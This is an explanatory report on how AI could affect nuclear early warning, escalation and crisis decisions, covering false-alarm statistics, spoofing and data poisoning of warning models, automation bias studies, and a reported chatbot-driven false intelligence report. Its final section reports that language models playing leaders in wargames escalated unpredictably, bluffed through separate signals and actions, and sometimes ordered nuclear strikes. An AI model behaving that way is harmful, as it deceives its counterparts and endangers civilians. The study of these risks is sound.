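Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. The military therefore buys or adapts models designed mainly for commercial customers, and the companies can try to set conditions on how it uses them. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting wanted the leading companies to adopt voluntary "red lines" against putting AI in charge of nuclear launches. They also thought that policymakers often do not understand the models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers know little about how nuclear forces operate in a crisis.

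Such a condition would probably have little effect on the uses described above. A company could refuse to let its model authorise a launch and still sell a system that summarises intelligence or ranks missile threats. According to people who described Palantir's ambitions to Albergotti, the company expects language models to take on more of the planning, and they might suggest strategies or even make targeting decisions on their own.

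Such conditions led to an open dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's AI safeguards. In February 2026, the Pentagon set Anthropic a deadline, at about the time American forces were preparing to use Claude in Iran. The Federation of American Scientists cites the dispute as a lesson for everyone working on AI and nuclear weapons, but that passage does not connect it to missile warning or launch decisions.

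## Could better warning software still produce a false alarm that people believe?

Better software would probably make false alarms rarer. It could also make people more likely to believe those that still occur, especially in a crisis, when they already expect an attack.

### What AI could improve

AI could help with early warning by checking more evidence in the few minutes available. A satellite detects a missile's heat only while the engines burn, and a ground radar detects the missile some minutes later, when it rises above the horizon. Software can combine readings from several sensors (sensor fusion) and use the satellite data to calculate where and when the missile should appear on radar. A radar detection there makes the warning much more credible. If a working radar finds nothing, the satellite probably detected something other than a missile. Officers already make this comparison,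 but software could do it for hundreds of objects at once.

Software could compare a signal with records of past launches, as Agahi describes. This could help because a rocket accelerates, and its heat changes when one stage burns out and the next ignites. Sunlight on clouds, which caused Petrov's alarm in 1983, doesn't show either pattern. Other programs could look for faulty equipment, such as a display whose missile count keeps jumping when no sensor is tracking any missiles.

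People who worry about AI often accept these benefits. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Their paper, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, lists greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, considers AI most useful for narrow tasks with backup systems and human oversight. Agahi adds that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, because that decision depends on political and military context the software may lack.

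### How believable is a single warning?

Context matters because, by Bayes' rule, the chance that a warning is real depends partly on how likely an attack was before the warning arrived (p). It also depends on the chance that the system detects a real attack (d) and the chance that it reports an attack when there is none (f).

P(attack, given a warning) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose software assesses the sensor data every ten minutes. It detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false positive in 1 of every 100,000 intervals, or about once every two years. Assume also that in calm times the chance of an attack in any interval is 1 in 10 million. These figures are illustrative, because the real error rates are secret and nobody knows the true chance of an attack.

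Over 10 million intervals there would be about one real attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. A warning would therefore have only about a 1% chance of being real, even though the system very rarely makes a mistake. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 10,000 per interval. The same 10 million intervals would contain about 1,000 attacks. The system would detect about 990 of them and still give about 100 false alarms, so the chance that a warning is real would be 990 in 1,090, or about 91%.

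The screens could look identical in both cases. A leader who believed the crisis warning would be wrong about one time in eleven.

The crisis figure of 1 in 10,000 per interval is also a pessimistic judgement about the adversary. Over thirteen days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis, it implies about a 17% chance of attack. If the true figure were 1 in a million, only about 9% of warnings would be real. A leader who assumed 1 in 10,000 would put that share at 91%, and better sensors would not correct the assumption.

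If engineers cut the false-positive rate to 1 in a million intervals, a false alarm would occur about once in 19 years. A warning would then have a 9% chance of being real in calm times and a 99% chance in the crisis. That would be a large improvement because officers would have far fewer alarms to misjudge. But after years of seeing the system perform well, they would have good reason to trust the next alarm and little experience of what the system's errors look like.

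### When a second sensor adds nothing

In calm times, a second warning from a system that fails for unrelated reasons raises the probability that an attack is real from 1% to about 99.9%. Two such systems would both give a false alarm in the same ten minutes only about once in 190,000 years. If the second warning comes from the same faulty model, it adds no evidence, because whatever caused the first error will cause it again. Most real pairs of systems probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

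| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Calm, one warning | 1% |
| Calm, second warning from an independent system | 99.9% |
| Calm, second system repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | 50% |
| Calm, second system repeats 1 in 10 of the first one's false alarms | 9% |
| Calm, second warning from the same faulty model | 1% |
| Crisis, one warning | 91% |
| Crisis, one warning, false positives ten times as common | 50% |

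Even a small overlap between the two systems' errors makes their agreement much less reliable. If the second system repeats 1% of the first's false alarms, a warning from both has no better than an even chance of being real.

Satellites and radars rarely make the same error, but sensor fusion software that interprets both sets of data with a single model could introduce the same error into both. The software may also respond to a satellite warning by searching harder for a faint radar signal in the expected place. That helps it find a real missile, but it also makes it more likely to mistake noise for one. Officers would then see warnings from both sensors, even though the satellite warning had partly caused the radar one.

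Engineers can reduce the problem by giving each sensor its own program and comparing only the conclusions. But they may then miss faint signals that show up only when a program examines all the data together.

People can double-count evidence too. Under the NORAD practice that Blair described, intelligence about Soviet intentions could replace a second sensor. But political tension is already why the crisis figure in the table is 91% instead of 1%. An officer who then treated the same tension as separate confirmation would become almost certain of an attack without learning anything new.

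### Why a learned system may fail in a crisis

The calculation assumes somebody knows the error rates. These would be hard to establish for a machine-learned classifier, because nobody has recorded a real nuclear attack. Engineers can use missile tests, space launches and simulations instead, but a test usually involves one or a few missiles from a familiar site, and a simulation includes only what its designers thought of.

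A military could measure false positives in peacetime. By the rule of three, about 300,000 intervals without a false alarm would show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, and at ten minutes per interval, that would take less than six years. But a thirteen-day crisis contains fewer than 1,900 intervals, too few to show the same thing. A system could perform perfectly for years in peacetime and still be much less reliable when an enemy is jamming radars or firing large numbers of conventional missiles. If false positives became ten times as common, the chance that a crisis warning was real would fall from 91% to about 50%, and officers could not tell from the display that it had fallen.

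A confidence score can mislead people even if the classifier works as designed. Engineers often train a classifier on similar numbers of missiles and harmless signals so that it sees enough of both. Its scores are then accurate only if about half of all suspicious signals are missiles. If only one suspicious signal in 10 million came from an attack, a signal with a score of 99.9% would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a missile. Engineers can correct for this, but only if they have a good estimate of how likely an attack is.

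Saltini warns that systems based on deep learning, which pass data through many layers of simulated neurons, can also give wrong results with high confidence, and in less predictable ways. An image model may detect an object that is not there. A warning system with this fault could mistake a harmless signal for a missile or miss a real one. It is hard to trace how such models reach their results, so officers with only a few minutes might be unable to find out what had triggered an alarm. Saltini wrote in early 2025 that engineers could make large models easier to interpret only by giving up some performance.

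Older software also fails, as the alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed, but in June 1980 the officers could see that the missile numbers made no sense. A machine-learning system that had learned the typical features of an attack might make errors that look much more like a real one, as the simulation data did in November 1979.

### Deliberate deception

An adversary could also cause errors on purpose. Spoofing feeds a sensor false signals, such as a radar echo with no object behind it. Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from, so that the model later misreads certain signals. A false-positive rate measured in normal conditions doesn't measure either danger, because the adversary chooses when the error will happen. If one model interprets several sensors, a single attack might cause it to misread data from all of them.

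Fabricated media can bypass the sensors. Shaw and colleagues' interviewees worried about fake audio or video of people whom a leader trusts, and about false reports that spread through many channels at once. "You don't have to touch a system to attack it," one of them said. The report also describes how data from phones and social media could help an adversary find the people who operate nuclear forces and distract, blackmail or deceive them. In March, Stanford security researcher Herbert Lin published three hypothetical escalations involving AI in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026): one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one during a NATO exercise in Europe.

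A state would rarely gain by faking an attack on a nuclear rival, since the rival might retaliate against it. A third party that wanted two enemies to fight would have a clearer motive. Shaw and colleagues also mention the opposite aim, making a leader doubt a real warning. A state planning an attack would have good reason to try this, perhaps by causing repeated false alarms until officers stopped paying attention.

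A deception could also contribute to a war that its author did not intend. A fake video of a general announcing mobilisation could convince a leader that war was likely, even though it would not make a satellite report a missile. In the illustrative figures above, that change of belief raises the leader's estimate of the chance that an ordinary false alarm is a real attack from 1% to 91%.

### Do people trust machines too much?

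Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine has raised no alarm (an error of omission).

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that started with an error in the automated decision aid. The units' established practice of relying on the automatic settings made the failures worse, so the crews were partly doing what their organisation had taught them to do.

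In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft with a transponder code used by airliners, while crew members reported a descending fighter. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an attack. They seem to have interpreted the data to fit that expectation, so they may not have distrusted the computer at all.

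Horowitz and Kahn studied trust in AI advice more systematically, with an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole plane. In most rounds they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. Some believed the advice came from an AI and others from a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing tests.

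They did so 23% of the time. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20%. It rose to 25% for people with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to be wary of it, that a little knowledge makes them overconfident, and that more knowledge makes them more discerning. People were also more likely to switch when the pictures were harder, and less likely if they had done well in practice.

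But switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. The results show how much people relied on the AI, but not how often it misled them.

Kahn and colleagues looked at this more directly in 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. When only rounds with wrong AI advice were included and the results were adjusted for age, skill and other differences, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the public hardly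 distinguished between the two.

This is encouraging, although training may not be the whole explanation. The cadets got 77% of practice answers right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The statistical adjustment allows for that gap, but it cannot remove every difference between people who choose a military career and those who do not. The public had also taken the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

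Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they call this algorithm aversion. That figure probably exaggerates people's distrust. Only about half of the rounds contained correct advice, so to reach 45%, participants would have had to reject it about nine times out of ten. Many had presumably already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

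Neither experiment tested errors of omission, and neither closely resembled a missile warning. Participants worked alone and lost nothing by being wrong, whereas warning officers confer with one another and know what is at stake. A highly reliable warning system might also produce more automation bias than these experiments did. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

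Distrust could also lead officers to dismiss a real warning. But for a country that could still retaliate from submarines, believing a false warning is the worse mistake, because nobody can take back a launch.

### A false report that reached the planners

An incident during the war with Iran suggests how an AI error can become widely accepted as fact. In spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The report was false. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (Raw Story, 2026). American forces came close to intercepting and boarding the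 ship (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*), but officials found the error shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

All of these accounts rely on one CNN story and its unnamed sources, so they do not confirm one another. If the story is accurate, a chatbot's guess became a formal intelligence report, and the people who acted on it may not have known how little evidence supported it. Officials had a chance to find the mistake because a boarding takes time to prepare, but a president who received a missile warning would have about seven minutes.

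One of Shaw and colleagues' interviewees had a similar fear about the president. Language models can instantly produce detailed, polished briefings, and a president might assume that subordinates had already thought carefully about the contents. The West Point results are less reassuring here because a president, unlike officers who can train for years with a warning system, may never have rehearsed a decision to use nuclear weapons.

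### Accurate information and poor judgement

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that even accurate software could contribute to a nuclear war. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for research on "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings tend not to keep pace with the number of victims. Slovic and Lin also argue that attention narrows in a crisis, so that saving troops or stopping an attack is easy to picture, while famine and the collapse of health care after a nuclear war seem remote.

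*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) relies mainly on a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and considered ending it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. In one group, 31.6% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the war, and in a separate group, 27.6% preferred one that would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for a strike of either size rose to 40%, because the smaller one looked moderate by comparison.

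These participants had correct casualty figures, so better information would not have removed the effect. Decision-support software that proposes options could make a nuclear strike seem reasonable by adding a more extreme option to the list. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* recommends designing such systems with the limits of human thinking in mind.

The experiment is good evidence that these biases exist, but it did not involve AI, a false alarm or a deadline, and its participants were not leaders. Slovic and Lin are therefore extrapolating when they argue that AI would amplify the biases by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* also predicts that AI will heighten some biases, but describes decision-making as a skill that people can learn and improve.

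Slovic and Lin give the example of a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official suspects hostile preparations. Such movement can be weak evidence of a coming attack, because the other side may have moved its launchers out of fear of being attacked itself. Suppose a country always moves its launchers before an attack, but also moves them in half of all other crises to protect them. By Bayes' rule, seeing them move then only doubles the odds of an attack, however good the software is at spotting them.

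## Could machines drive a crisis upwards faster than leaders can stop it?

A country that moves its missile launchers because it fears an attack may frighten its rival into doing the same. Software could shorten the time between such moves and leave leaders less chance to interrupt them. Automated trading has contributed to a stock-market crash that took only minutes, but no war has started this way. Leaders close to a nuclear war would have strong reasons to stop, which the simplest models of escalation leave out.

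### How fear feeds on itself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a problem he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may guess that the burglar thinks so. Each then has a reason to fire first.

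The danger depends on how much a first strike would reduce the damage a government expects to suffer. Suppose it rates the damage from a surprise attack at 100. If all its rival's missiles are in silos, striking first might reduce the damage to 40. A government that cared only about limiting damage would strike if it thought an attack was more than 40% likely. Its rival can do the same sum, and may become more afraid as it sees the government approaching that threshold. If the rival also has missiles on submarines, striking first might only reduce the damage to 95, so the government would strike only if it thought an attack was more than 95% likely.

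The security dilemma is a similar process that usually takes years. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both may end up less secure. In *Indo-Pacific Missile Arsenals*, Panda (2023) sees such dilemmas in the missile build-ups around North Korea and the Taiwan Strait and warns that they increase the risk of nuclear escalation.

### The same escalation at two speeds

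Both processes are feedback, because each side's action causes the other's next one. In a simple model, each side replies with a move 1.2 times as strong as the last one it faced. If the first move has a strength of 1, the strength after n replies is 1.2^n, which first passes 100 on the 26th reply. If 1 stands for a border incident and 100 for the first use of a nuclear weapon, escalating from one to the other takes six and a half days at one reply every six hours, but only 26 minutes at one a minute.

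| Each reply, compared with the last move | Replies needed to pass 100 | At one every six hours | At one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times | Never | – | – |
| 1.1 times | 49 | 12¼ days | 49 minutes |
| 1.2 times | 26 | 6½ days | 26 minutes |
| 1.5 times | 12 | 3 days | 12 minutes |

A crisis grows when each reply is stronger than the move before it, regardless of how fast the replies come. Faster replies let a growing crisis escalate further before anyone intervenes, but they end a shrinking one sooner. Suppose leaders need ten minutes to understand what is going on and order a halt. They would probably lose nothing by taking that time if replies came every six hours. If replies came every minute, the moves would become about six times as strong while they deliberated.

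A crisis can also grow when both sides are trying to calm it. Suppose each side replies with 90% of the force it thinks it faced, but overestimates that force by a third. Each reply is then again 1.2 times as strong as the move that prompted it. Software that overestimated an opponent's actions could therefore cause escalation even if its designers had told it to be restrained.

Most importantly, the model leaves out leaders' reasons to stop. It keeps the multiplier at 1.2 however dangerous the crisis becomes, but real leaders may become more cautious as the stakes rise. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to bomb the missile site if this happened, but Kennedy held back, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day. The model also leaves out bargaining, pressure from allies, and the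 time it takes to move ships and troops, which faster software cannot shorten much.

### Thirteen minutes on the stock market

The standard example of machines driving one another too fast is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings on it that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

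At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. The company left the sale to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it was selling.

High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first to buy the contracts. They soon began reselling them, often to one another. This pushed up the trading volume, which made the program sell even faster. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. At 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

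At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return. The company has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the timing supports its explanation.

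The trouble lasted longer in individual shares, which had not stopped trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'Artificial Escalation'* describes the event as trading algorithms wiping out "trillions of dollars" in under an hour, but leaves out this recovery.

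Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency programs traded in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. The firms running them and slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The official inquiry relied partly on an early version of this study, so the two are not independent. Their explanation is also incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a CFTC official said this conduct had helped create the conditions for the crash.

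### Could there be a "flash war"?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has argued for years that something similar could happen in war, with the two sides' autonomous weapons reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene. He set out the comparison in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that such a "flash war" would be disastrous.

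The comparison with financial trading holds up well on secrecy, since trading firms hide their algorithms from competitors and armies have even more reason to do so. Neither side could therefore test how its weapons would behave against the other's, and even if each system worked as designed, the two together might behave in ways neither side intended. Software also makes errors possible on a larger scale. Scharre points out that thousands of drones running the same program might all make the same mistake at once, which is very unlikely with thousands of soldiers.

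Scharre also stresses that an exchange can halt all trading, whereas in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that armed forces build automatic pauses into their own AI systems. But a side that paused alone could be at a disadvantage, so each side would have a reason to let its weapons fight longer before pausing. Losses in war would also be permanent, whereas exchanges were able to cancel some of the worst trades of 2010.

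The comparison with trading programs is weaker on how the escalation would reach nuclear weapons. The trading programs had permission to make the trades that caused the crash. An autonomous weapon might have permission to shoot down a drone or attack a radar, but the United States, Britain, France and China have said that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never give up that decision. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system, though it does not say that a machine would launch the strike. Even where people keep the decision, a flash war could destroy ships and bases within minutes, and leaders might then have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons without knowing who started the fighting or why.

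There is also little sign that fighting on this scale is close. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that warfare too fast for people to control might be several decades away. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s, but crews have rarely used them in combat. Scharre's estimate depends on how quickly the technology improves and how quickly armed forces adopt it, and fear of a faster enemy could speed up adoption. He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

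### What happened in RAND's wargame

RAND explored these questions in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), which includes a wargame with human players. In the scenario, also described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China had become the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All sides had autonomous weapons, and players could choose how much freedom to give the weapons.

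The speed of these weapons led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also gave their weapons more or less autonomy to signal how determined they were. A government that lets its weapons fire without human approval shows that it is serious by giving up some of its ability to back down, but this may also leave it unable to stop an exchange it does not want.

RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An enemy who attacks a crewed ship knows that the ship's government will find the deaths hard to ignore. Machines would also probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to calm things down. A captain who turns a warship back could be offering a way out or moving to a better firing position, and software trained only to detect threats might not account for the first possibility.

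RAND calls the report exploratory, and it is weak evidence about how often such escalation would happen. The autonomous weapons were imaginary, so they behaved as people assumed such weapons would. One game without a comparison group also cannot show that the players would have avoided escalation if people had controlled all the weapons.

A later study did use comparison groups. In early 2023 the Washington think tank CSIS ran crisis simulations in which it randomly varied how advanced the rival's AI was, with some uncertainty about this for the players. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies, and they generally combined several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. This suggests that people do not panic simply because a rival has better AI. But it does not contradict the RAND game, in which escalation resulted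 from how fast the weapons acted. (Other researchers have put language models in the players' seats, with different results.)

### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

A conventional conflict can also become nuclear because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. In the 1980s, Barry Posen warned that if NATO destroyed Soviet radars and communications to protect its own aircraft, Soviet leaders would know less about what was happening just when they most needed to know that NATO's aims were limited.

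James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, updated the argument in a 2018 article, *Escalation through Entanglement*. He uses "entanglement" to mean the ways nuclear and conventional forces depend on or threaten each other. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China might attack America's infrared warning satellites only to get its conventional missiles past American defences. American leaders could see the attack as an attempt to blind them before a nuclear strike.

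Acton describes two further pressures to act early, which apply even if a government has correctly understood why the enemy attacked. A government that is losing its communications may fear that it will soon be unable to order retaliation. It may also fear losing the chance to limit the damage from a nuclear war, since it needs working sensors to find enemy missiles before launch or intercept them afterwards.

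The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* gives another example, two American radars in Japan that detect missile launches in the region. According to media reports that Carnegie considers credible, their data also help to defend the American homeland. In a regional war, a Chinese commander might regard the radars as ordinary targets, while officers in Washington might see an attack on them as a threat to their defences against nuclear missiles. Anti-satellite weapons could cause the same confusion. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites China's 2007 test and India's 2019 test as signs that satellites serving both nuclear and conventional forces are at risk.

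AI could make such attacks more likely if it helps choose targets. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), an Arms Control Association brief by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, considers a limited attack on an enemy's conventional forces. Staff officers would normally check the plan for anything that might look like an attack on nuclear forces. Software with poor training data could underestimate this danger and put a nuclear command post on the target list. If the weapons were also partly autonomous, the people supervising the planning and the people supervising the weapons might each assume the others had checked.

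Klare and Liang accept that the software could also consider more possibilities than a human staff, and do it faster. A program could check every target against a list of known dual-use sites without skipping any from fatigue. But it could protect only the sites on the list, and states keep many of their nuclear facilities secret. Even with better software, the attacker may not know what a target means to the other side.

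### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The closest recent case of strikes near nuclear sites came during the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in it. On 7 May India struck nine places it described as terrorist camps, and over the next three days both countries attacked military sites with drones and missiles.

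On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, and satellite images confirmed damage. One base was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Another was near Sargodha, a few kilometres from the Kirana Hills, where some analysts think Pakistan stores nuclear warheads. Claims soon spread online that India had hit the storage site. The Indian air force denied striking the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. An independent analyst later pointed to a satellite image with an apparent impact mark in the hills, but the mark does not show that India damaged or aimed at anything nuclear.

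In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack infrastructure related to nuclear weapons, and says that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters, which can reasonably be called an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure. But no public evidence shows that India was trying to disable Pakistan's nuclear forces, or that an autonomous weapon chose the target.

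How Pakistan interpreted the strikes matters as much as what India intended. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the Pakistani prime minister, said that the armed forces had only about 30 seconds to judge whether the missile flying towards Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. That is a politician's account after the event, and Pakistan could have waited for the missile to land, as it did in 2022. On 10 May Pakistan announced a meeting of the committee that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that one had been planned. Outsiders cannot tell whether the announcement was a signal, a real precaution or the result of confusion.

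That afternoon, after American officials had pressed both governments, senior officers from the two armies agreed by telephone to stop. The fighting therefore did not keep growing as in the feedback model. The conflict had lasted four days, which gave people time to intervene. If the strikes had come every few minutes, India might have hit several more bases before anyone could arrange that call.

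### Could AI find hidden missiles?

AI could also raise the pressure to strike first by exposing the submarines and mobile missiles that make it safe to wait. Michael Horowitz sets out both sides of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Drones could spend long periods watching the trucks that carry mobile missiles, while software combined their pictures with data from satellites and other sensors. Sensors on the seabed could detect submarines in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy has already tried using machine learning to improve on human trackers.

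Klare and Liang expect missiles on land to become vulnerable first. Some of the technology for finding submarines, such as lasers and detectors of small magnetic changes, is still immature. Horowitz adds that underwater drones would have to be quiet, run for a long time on small batteries and send reports through water, which blocks most radio signals. Covering the likely routes of even a few submarines would take very many sensors. An Atlantic Council study of underwater drones for the defence of Taiwan also found that the drones were slow and had limited communications.

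Finding a launcher is also only the first step towards destroying it. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in the 15 minutes after a drone spots it, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep track of it, send its new position to a weapon in flight, and do the same for every other launcher in the country at once.

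A country with 20 launchers would probably keep at least one even if the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per launcher, that chance rises to 82%, which still leaves almost a one in five chance that a nuclear missile survives. The defender can improve these odds with decoys, tunnels and jamming, and a decoy that fools the attacker's software once may fool it again. An attacker who could not test the software against a real enemy would have trouble knowing whether its success rate was 99% or 60%.

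These difficulties would deter a cautious attacker, but they may not reassure the country whose missiles are at risk. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn point out in a 2018 RAND paper that beliefs about an AI capability can affect deterrence whether or not the capability exists. If a state used swarms of drones to hunt conventional missile launchers in a regional war, a nuclear-armed rival might assume that its own launchers were next. Klare and Liang think the rival could respond by putting more warheads on missiles that it can launch on warning. They also worry that, during a crisis, a country could mistake surveillance drones near its nuclear forces for armed ones, or mistake a drone crashing into a launcher for the start of an attack.

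Horowitz also thinks AI could make a crisis safer, such as by giving leaders earlier warning. Surveillance can reassure a government too, if it shows a rival's launchers parked as usual. But the same pictures may alarm the rival, because they show where to aim. Pictures of launchers leaving their garages could make generals more eager to act, as German intelligence on Russian preparations did in 1914.

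The danger is therefore greatest for states with few missiles and few places to hide them. Horowitz expects countries such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate their nuclear forces than a country confident that its submarines would survive an attack.

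## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

Language models that play leaders in simulated crises often threaten nuclear strikes and sometimes order them. How often depends heavily on the simulation's rules and the wording of the models' instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation in one study, but at least 93% of the time in another.

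### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and a few simulations ended in nuclear use. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This suggests that such training encourages restraint, but one model without it is not enough to be sure.

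In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Players first recommended rules of engagement and then a response as the crisis developed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether people or models would have been quicker to use them.

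### A tournament of 21 games

The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army.

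On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and separately chose what it would actually do (the action), so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing the other's choice.

The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a number, but the models saw only the descriptions. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions scored 0, and announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125. A limited nuclear strike scored 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres 1,000.

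The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory. A side won outright if it took a five-point lead, and otherwise the side ahead at the end won.

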